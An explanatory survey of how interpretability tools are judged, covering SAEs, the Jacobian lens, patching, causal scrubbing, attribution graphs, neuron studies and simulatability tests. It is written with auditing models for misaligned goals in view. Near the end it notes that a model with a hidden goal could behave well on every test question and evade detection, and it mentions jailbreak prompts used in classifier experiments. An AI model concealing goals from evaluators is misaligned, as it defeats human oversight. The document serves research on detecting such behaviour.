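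Later results make the advantage look less fundamental. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens (0.5 to 10% of a typical training run). This short final stage closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss. On two small models, it usually matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same amount of data. A very small add-on to the SAE alone achieved more than half of the benefit. If so little retraining is enough, most of the features learned from reconstruction were probably usable already, and much of the extra damage came from one error that is easy to correct. The retrained SAEs improved on some tests of whether features match known concepts and got worse on others.

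Lee and Heimersheim tested whether end-to-end training finds the directions that matter most to the model. If it does, pushing an activation along one of those directions should change the model's predictions more than pushing it along an ordinary SAE feature. In GPT-2, it changed them less. Lee and Heimersheim caution that they compared SAEs with similar numbers of active features, which may be unfair to end-to-end SAEs because these preserve the model's outputs better with the same number.

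### The right output by a different route

A network can often produce the same answer in more than one way. Suppose the toy model has another number, h4, which is always 0 and which the output rule also multiplies by 5. A tool that moves the 1 from h2 to h4 produces the same output through a path that the model never uses.

Braun and colleagues raised this objection to their own method, and their results suggest it is a real problem. With the end-to-end SAE inserted, the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, even though the predictions were equally good. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starts also learned quite different features. Many sets of features can apparently lead to nearly the same predictions, and they can't all be the ones the model uses.

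Their remedy was to make the later layers match as well:

loss = KL divergence + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) + β × (average squared error at the later layers)

The added term excludes the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can still drop anything that the later layers don't use. The table compares three SAEs that increase the model's loss by similar amounts.

| What training matches | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Rise in loss |
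|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the extra term, the errors in the last layers were almost the same as for an ordinary SAE, and the features recurred across random initializations. Most of the reduction in the number of active features remained. The term works by restoring the activation criterion at other layers, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may also bring back some features that matter little to the output.

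Chen and colleagues give an even clearer example of an output score improving for the wrong reason. They kept a trained SAE fixed and trained small changes to the language model around it, so that the model's predictions with the SAE inserted came closer to its original ones. In their main experiments on Google's Gemma models, they changed only the layers after the SAE. The SAE's description of every activation therefore stayed the same, yet the gap in loss from the original model shrank by 30 to 55%. When they inserted seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B and adapted all the layers, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78.

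This is useful for someone who is content to study the adapted model instead of the original. For an investigator who wants to know whether the original model has a misaligned goal, the improved score is no evidence that the SAE describes that model more accurately.

### Carrying over the effect of a suggestion

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., October 2026) compared the two objectives on a change in behavior. Two open models read first-person accounts of difficult ethical situations and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. Some prompts also said that the user thought the writer was in the wrong. This remark lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and a Gemma model's from 76.2% to 72.6%. The models often didn't mention the remark. A keyword search of 500 responses from each found 113 acknowledgments by the DeepSeek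 model and 4 by the Gemma model.

The researchers then trained a small network to edit the activations in a middle layer so that the model would react as if it had received the other prompt, with the remark either added or taken away. They trained one version of the network to reproduce the activations from the other prompt, and another to reproduce the next-token probabilities. To compare probabilities token by token, they kept the text of the response fixed. The score is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the edits remove:

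recovery = 1 − (KL divergence from the target with the edits) / (KL divergence from the target without them)

For the DeepSeek model, recovery was 47.8% with the output-trained edits and 20.4% with the activation-trained edits. For Gemma, the activation-trained edits could give a negative score, meaning they left the model further from the target than no edits. These edits came closer to the target activations in the middle layer, but that was not enough to change the behavior.

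The comparison somewhat favored the output-trained network, because it had been trained to increase recovery and could edit every position, while the activation-trained network edited only from the final question onward. These differences less easily explain the negative scores on Gemma, because a network that comes closer to the right activations should help at least a little.

The output-trained edits could also have worked through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Im and colleagues found that many of the most influential edits fell on the words of the question and on filler such as line breaks and punctuation. They then patched in the model's real activations from the other prompt at those positions. This recovered 16.2% for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times more than patching random positions did. So the edits had identified positions where the models do carry the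 user's remark. But for DeepSeek, the real activations at those positions account for less than half of what the edits achieved. The remainder could lie at other positions or be an effect that only the edits produce.

### The Jacobian lens

An SAE trained on the output learns indirectly which directions the later layers respond to. The *Jacobian lens* measures this response directly, using the slopes. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026).

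A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final layer's activation would change after a small change to each number in an earlier activation. The researchers compute the table for the same token position and for all later ones, and average it over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts and over positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J and converts the result into a score for every token, just as the model does with its final activation. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activation tends to make the model say, now or later. J averages slopes over many prompts because the slopes from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how it uses the concept in that prompt.

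In the toy model with the hidden trigger, the lens would have slopes of 0 for h1, 5 for h2 and −20 for h3, so it would give h1 no weight, however large h1 was. It would get the −20 even from ordinary data. A real network is nonlinear, though, and some of its slopes may be close to zero until the trigger appears.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, "orange" topped the lens's list at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the list, then "seven" at later layers. None of these words appeared in the model's output.

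The lens would fail a reconstruction test badly, because the few lens directions that are strongly active at any moment account for at most 10% of the variation in an activation. To test how much this small part matters, the researchers built a direction for each of many concepts from the model's activations when someone asks about that concept. They split each direction into a part made of 16 lens directions, which held 6 to 7% of its variation, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and used each part to try to switch its choice to another item. With changes of equal size, the lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

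In this result, a small share of the variation had most of the effect. The test also favors the lens, which selects directions by their effect on the model's words. Other experiments in the same paper show that later layers use a great deal that the lens leaves out. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it chose an adjective, but no word like "adjective" appeared in the lens. Such words did appear when the researchers asked the model to name the part of speech. The model also still wrote fluently after the researchers suppressed the lens directions, although it had trouble with more complex reasoning. The lens is therefore a partial description of the model by the output criterion.

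An interpretability tool trained only to match the model's final answer can miss the steps that lead to it. The *tuned lens*, an older tool, applies a matrix to each layer's activations, and researchers fit that matrix to reproduce the model's final predictions. On problems with an unspoken intermediate step, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of that step. An investigator looking for the reasons behind an answer would want to see the step.

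### Improvements to the lens

Barez and colleagues list two main limits of the lens. It works with single tokens, so a word like "photoperiodism", which the model may handle as several tokens, has no direction of its own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to extend the lens to such concepts. The lens is also informative only in the middle of the model, from about 38% to 92% of the way up in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Below that range its lists are mostly noise, and above it they show little more than the next token.

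*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) is evidence that the early layers contain something the model could put into words, despite the noise there. The slopes for an early layer are calculated back through all the layers above it, and errors can accumulate on the way. The R-lens keeps these errors smaller by treating certain quantities in the calculation as constants. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14.

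Blank and colleagues also tested whether these earlier readings matter to the answer. On 30 two-step questions, they removed the direction for the intermediate answer, such as "Japan", from the activations. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the original lens's. In the smallest models they tested, the R-lens had no overall advantage in reading intermediate concepts.

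Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further version, the J++ lens. The original lens gives every token position equal weight in the average, including positions with very noisy slopes. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes separate slopes for each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It also adopts the R-lens's changes. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens or the R-lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

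The original lens does not seem to work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the *logit lens*, a simpler method that reads an early activation as if it were the final one. The logit lens ranked the correct answer higher in all 11 layers tested. The experimenter computed the slopes from only 30 passages of text, while Anthropic used a thousand prompts, but using 150 passages made almost no difference. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and may have little of the unspoken reasoning that the lens is meant to find. Other attempts have gone better. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reproduced some of the findings on an open model, in a commentary that Anthropic published alongside the paper.

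## The case for matching the effects of interventions

The slopes behind the Jacobian lens predict how a small change to an activation would affect the output. To meet the intervention criterion, a tool must also predict the effects of larger changes, such as deleting or replacing part of a computation.

The argument for matching intervention effects is that people use explanations to predict what would happen if something were different. If a model refused a request because it recognized malware, it would have answered had it not recognized malware. Reconstruction and output scores don't test this, since they only check whether a description fits the computation that took place. A developer who wants to remove a misaligned goal needs to know which part to change and what else the change will affect.

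One objection is that an intervention can put a model into a state it would never reach on its own, and its behavior in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Researchers reduce this problem by using values from the model's other runs instead of made-up ones.

### Patching

In a common test case, GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to" and should continue with "Mary". *Circuit Discovery* explains that researchers score the answer by a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Here the measure M is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

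To find out where the model keeps track of who gave the milk, an experimenter runs it on this clean prompt and saves the activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the milk, so that "John" is the right answer. Finally, they repeat the corrupted run, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there. The share of the effect recovered is

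recovery = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))

Suppose M is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and patching one activation raises it from −3 to 1. The patch recovers 4 of the 6 points between the two runs, or 67%. *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, the documentation for a set of interpretability tests, traces this measure to work by Wang and colleagues in 2022. It warns that the score depends on the prompts and the kind of replacement, and that a high score doesn't show that only the patched part could have produced the effect.

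The measured effect also depends on the direction of the patch. A model might store the same number in two places and use whichever copy is larger. If both copies are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, patching either clean copy into the corrupted run recovers 100% of the effect, so the two shares add up to 200%. Patching one corrupted copy into the clean run doesn't change the output, so each copy looks unimportant.

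### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a whole behavior makes many claims at once. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test them together by making every swap of activations that should leave the behavior unchanged if the explanation is right.

In one of its examples, a model reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number don't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test could go like this:

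1. Choose another input at random from those that agree with the original on what A is supposed to check. In (8, 0, 4), the first number is also greater than 3, so A should give an equivalent result.
2. Apply the same rule inside A. It supposedly ignores the second and third numbers, so take those from yet another random input.
3. Do the same for B, with an input such as (1, 9, 2), whose second number is greater than 3.
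4. Give C its value from any input at all.
5. Let D combine these values, and record how well the model does. Repeat many times and average.

Redwood Research prefers random swaps to setting values to zero because people who say a part "doesn't matter" usually mean that its values carry no information about the task. Later layers may still need those values to stay in their usual range, which random swaps preserve while removing the information.

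The researchers applied the test to a small model that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They used a scale on which 100% was the loss of the intact model and 0% was the loss with randomly shuffled labels. They claimed that three attention heads, the units that move information between token positions, supplied the answer. Two heads checked that the string began with an open parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind, and the third checked that no parenthesis closed before one had opened. The score was 88% when they added an account of how the first two heads got their information, 84% when they added an account of the third head instead, and 72% when they added both.

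A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. The hypothesis that the whole model computes the answer, with no further detail, permits almost no swaps and would score close to 100%. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless the explanations are about equally specific.

The test also helped improve an explanation of *induction*, in which a model continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" because the pair appeared earlier in the text. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the model's performance. A revised account that included several more paths of information recovered 86%.

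An incomplete explanation can score well. A model may have a shortcut and a mechanism that suppresses the shortcut where it would fail. On data where the shortcut works, the suppressing mechanism only hurts performance, so an explanation that leaves it out can score higher than the complete one. And if two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one a part of the model detects.

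Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later said its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability. Shlegeris thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that other researchers had little incentive to adopt a test that made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of toy models for modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

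### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should not change the behavior, while an *interchange intervention* makes a swap that should change the answer in a particular way. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses interchange interventions to decide whether a simple algorithm accurately summarizes a network.

Their example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. To claim that a network works this way, a researcher has to say which of its neurons hold the result for each pair.

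The experimenter then picks a base input and a source input. They run the network on the source and save the values of the neurons that supposedly hold the result for the second pair. They then run the network on the base, overwriting those neurons with the saved values. They make the same swap in the algorithm to predict the network's output.

| Run | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Algorithm's answer |
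|---|---|---|---|
| Base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base, with the second result from the source | True | True | True |

Both original inputs give False, but the swap should give True. A network that had merely memorized the answers to the possible inputs would have no particular reason to produce it. The score over many swaps is

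interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps where network and algorithm give the same answer) / (all swaps)

If the base and the source are always the same input, this measure is just how accurately the algorithm predicts the network's outputs. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm, and it matched the algorithm on every swap.

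Tool C, the rule that the toy model's output is h1 divided by 2, would also fail the test. If the base is (10, 1), the source is (−10, −1) and we swap only h1, Tool C predicts that the output falls from 5 to −5, but it stays at 5. Each number in the swapped activation (−10, 1) occurs in the data, although the combination does not.

In a trained network, the result for one pair may be spread over many neurons that also have other functions. In the method Geiger and colleagues describe, the researcher first has to propose an algorithm. The method then searches for a rotation of the activation that gives each of the algorithm's intermediate results its own directions, so that an experimenter can swap each result separately. They report that this succeeds for a network trained on the shapes task, although more than one algorithm can pass the same test.

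### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed *attribution graphs* in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to try to derive explanations from the model instead of from the researcher's guesses. The Dallas experiment, in which replacing Texas with California changed the answer to "Sacramento", tested a step in one of these graphs.

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each token position separately. A *transcoder* is a relative of the SAE that reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using a small number of active features. In the *cross-layer transcoder* that Ameisen and colleagues trained, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

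ŷ(ℓ) = sum of what all active features from layers 1 to ℓ write to layer ℓ

Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the best version had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the test included only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

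A replacement model that gives a different output from the original half the time can't reliably explain any one answer. The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. They fix the attention patterns, and the divisors the model uses to rescale its activations, at their values from the original run. They also add an error term at each layer for the difference between the MLP's original output and the output of the features. If the MLP produced (3, 4) and the features produce (3, 3.5), the error term is (0, 0.5).

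The error term makes the local replacement's outputs exactly match the original's on that prompt, so the match can't count in the replacement's favor. Nor does it show what would happen after a change. When an experimenter alters a feature, the error term stays at (0, 0.5), whatever the real MLP would have done.

With these quantities fixed, the influence of one active feature on another is a simple product:

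influence of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The attribution graph shows these influences as arrows running from the prompt through the features to the answer. Error terms are nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behavior by about 20%.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the features for a 9 instead, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but would have given 92 in the second case.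 The graph correctly predicted which path would fail, but not the exact answer.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also removed each feature in the graph in turn, on 20 prompts, and measured how much the downstream features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influences predicted by the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. Few pairs had a strong predicted influence and no real effect, or the reverse.

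The experimenters hold attention fixed during the intervention, just as they did when they built the graph, so this agreement is nearly guaranteed for a direct arrow between two features. The experiment mainly tests whether effects continue correctly along a chain, from one feature to a second and on to a third.

To test the chains, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. The replacement model matched the direction of the effects better than their size.

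The case studies used a less strict standard. The researchers usually changed groups of related features together and chose the layer where this had the most effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect. So the evidence supports using the graphs to form hypotheses about the main steps, but it is much weaker for the details.

The method fails completely on some prompts. When a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled text, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because the choice depended on attention patterns, which the method takes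 as given.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested circuit tracing on a behavior whose mechanism researchers had already partly worked out. GPT-2 small favors years after 11 when given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones across a wide range of starting years. The cross-layer transcoder also had features that favor larger numbers, but some looked like entries in a lookup table. One influential feature contributed only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, so combining many prompts might have given clearer results.

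The transcoder's design may encourage it to skip steps. Using a separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues saw a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but they acknowledge that the original model may use the chain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder could rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations and still match the network's behavior. An auditor needs the lost steps to tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or looked it up.

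### A feature for something the network never memorized

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, reduced the problem to a network simple enough to check by eye. It takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Every number has its own pair of neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network, and on random inputs it learned almost exactly the network's own solution.

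Then Olah repeated one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. When the repeats made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that detected this input and produced the right output in one step. The network has no such shortcut and processes this input like any other. The transcoder learned the shortcut because training penalizes active features, and activating one feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating three. The false feature didn't form when either the repetition or the penalty was removed.

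A simplified version shows how an intervention would expose the false feature. Suppose the feature has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that strength to all three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), the strength is 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1), which matches the real network. If we lower the first input to 0.9, the real network returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the false feature's strength falls to 0.9 and the output becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The false feature makes each output depend on all three inputs, when each output of the real network depends on only one.

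Olah points out that this risk began with transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, so an awkward choice of features makes the description hard to use but not false. A transcoder describes a computation, and it can match every output while misrepresenting how the network produces it. Matching the network layer by layer limits how far the transcoder's computation can diverge from the network's, but the example involves only a single layer.

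The remedy Olah tried is to match slopes as well as outputs, by adding a penalty to the transcoder's training:

penalty = ‖J(network) − J(transcoder)‖²

J is the table of each output's slope with respect to each input. The penalty removed the false feature, but the features for the three individual numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, where overlapping concepts would blur the slopes. A transcoder could also reduce the penalty artificially by adding features that are barely active but have steep slopes.

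### Taking the weights apart

*Parameter decomposition* avoids training an imitation of the network. It splits the network's own weights, θ, into components that add up to the original:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

Training aims to find simple components, only a few of which the network needs for any given input. An investigator can then subtract a component from the network's actual weights and run the network with the weights that remain.

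The researcher Lucius Bushnaq has proposed, as a general requirement behind this approach, that removing (ablating) any part of a description should correspond to some change in the original network's weights. A weaker version that allows changes to activations is easy to meet, because one can remove a feature from a transcoder, compute the new output and paste it into the model, even if the model contains nothing like that feature.

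Suppose one layer multiplies two numbers by 5, and the model represents "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "fox" as (0.6, 0.8). A tool might describe the layer as three components, one for each animal. Removing the fox component should then change the output for "fox" to (0, 0) and leave the other two outputs unchanged. No setting of the layer's four weights can do this, because the layer only multiplies and adds. If it still gives (5, 0) for "cat" and (0, 5) for "dog", it must give 0.6 × (5, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 5) = (3, 4) for "fox". The three-component description therefore fails to match the effects of interventions, but a description with one component for each of the two numbers does match them.

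Olah's false feature fails in a similar way. The network handles (1, 1, 1) with the same neurons that it uses for (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Switching off any of these neurons would also change the network's output for one of the other three inputs.

Bushnaq's requirement is looser than the sum above. If a network has mechanisms A, B and C, some set of weights must exist for each combination that remains after removing one or two of them, but these sets don't have to add up to the original weights. Any components that do add up to the original weights meet the requirement automatically, even if they come from a random split. The requirement can therefore rule out a false description without establishing that another one is true, and parameter decomposition chooses among the remaining descriptions by favoring few, simple components.

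### Studying the neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons instead of training a second model to untangle them. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

Researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders largely because single neurons seemed to do unrelated jobs. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition, in which a network packs concepts together, seemed to explain this. Cammarata helped find the circuit that originally illustrated the idea, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He now thinks the team misread it. If the network were storing the car there, later neurons should read it back out from that combination of dog neurons, but none do.

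Cammarata blames the confusing neurons mostly on design flaws in the old image model and on weak tools. In a retrained version with a better design but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The exact figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activity. Cammarata thinks many neurons with apparently mixed jobs started with one job that gradually broadened. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

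This would solve several problems for the intervention criterion. A neuron is already part of the model, so switching it off is a real change to the weights, and there are no error terms to hold fixed. A researcher's label for the neuron can still be wrong. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to respond to unrelated contexts, but in many of them the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

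The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how few neurons a model needs at a time. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the study used a Qwen model that activates only some groups of neurons for each token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups raised the loss by just 2.9%, though the experimenters left one always-active group untouched.

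That result came from one model, so inneratom-ai applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many. A complete explanation of one token therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is easy to understand. This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job.

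Interventions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) give Cammarata more support. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's activations, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model promoted the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who studied only what activates the neuron would see two unrelated topics, but its contribution is the same in both. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons.

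In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accepts part of the argument, partly because a parameter decomposition method called VPD found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. Heavy packing would produce more components than neurons. But Linsefors still expects something like superposition in the running total that passes from layer to layer, where the need for compression is greater. SAEs and NLAs usually read that running total, so someone who wants to know what an activation contains would still have a use for them even if MLP neurons were readable.

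## The case for judging tools by predicted behavior and practical use

Researchers who disagree about neurons, features and components mostly share the goal of knowing what a model will do and changing it when necessary. Some therefore judge a tool by its results rather than by how well its description matches the model's internals. In one version of this view, an explanation is good if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team advocates the other version, in which a tool is good if it beats simple methods at a task that matters.

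### Eagles and penguins

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used this example to introduce a test of *counterfactual simulatability* for explanations in ordinary language. The general idea was already several years old. But earlier tests of written explanations asked people to predict the very answer that the explanation was about, and the explanation could simply give that answer away. The new test uses different questions:

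1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes several related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. People infer from the explanation how the model should answer each one, and set aside the questions that the explanation doesn't settle.
4. The model answers the remaining questions.

The main score is

precision = (questions where the model answers as people inferred) / (questions that the explanation settles)

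A second score, *generality*, is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions that the explanation settles. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it settles a wider range of questions.

On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. In one failure, GPT-4 said it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then said it would not be hard to find pork belly there.

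An explanation's precision was almost uncorrelated with how convincing people found it (0.01), while different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.39. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to give explanations people like may not make those explanations better at predicting the model's behavior.

Precision doesn't show how much the explanation helped. A precision of 80% would show no benefit if readers could predict 80% of the answers without the explanation. Some of the questions also tested the wrong thing. One model's explanation compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier, and the follow-up question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader would need the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

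### What an explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues dealt with both problems. Their gain measure compares an observer's accuracy with and without the explanation, and they used five language models as observers. Most of their questions came from real records. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, and the follow-up question would describe another patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two details.

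The explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The average gain was 43% of the possible improvement on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations did not measurably help.

No explanation could have brought the gain to 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

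One objection is that an observer can predict behavior without learning anything about the model's internals, because any sensible explanation might help by pointing out what matters in the question. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
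|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Between 88% and 95% of the gain remained after the swap. An outsider who saw only the question and the answer could therefore supply most of what helped the observers. The remaining advantage is small but appears in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. Part of it may come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which the outsider didn't see. This reasoning can't explain the result for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any.

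Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table below shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
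|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The sentence in the passage with the most influence on the answer | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The word or phrase with the most influence on the answer | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Llama's step-by-step reasoning also improved predictions of the *other* models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of its benefit had little to do with Llama in particular. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which any careful reader could have noticed. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when that office was founded.

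Defenders of the test can reply that these experiments show how to fix it, by crediting an explanation only for what it adds to the best explanation available from outside the model. Researchers have since applied a similar test to tools that read activations. But this fix makes the choice of questions more important. If a model with a hidden goal behaves well on every question in the test, an outsider will predict its answers perfectly, and a tool that has found the goal can't improve on those predictions.

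### A simple classifier beats sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a similar standard to SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with a task as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible or improve on existing methods for it.

The task was to tell from the activations of Gemma 2 9B whether a user was asking for something harmful. The researchers deliberately made this difficult by including harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are text designed to get around a model's refusals, and innocent requests about harmful text, such as how many words it contained. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

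The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The metric was AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The probe reached 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt.

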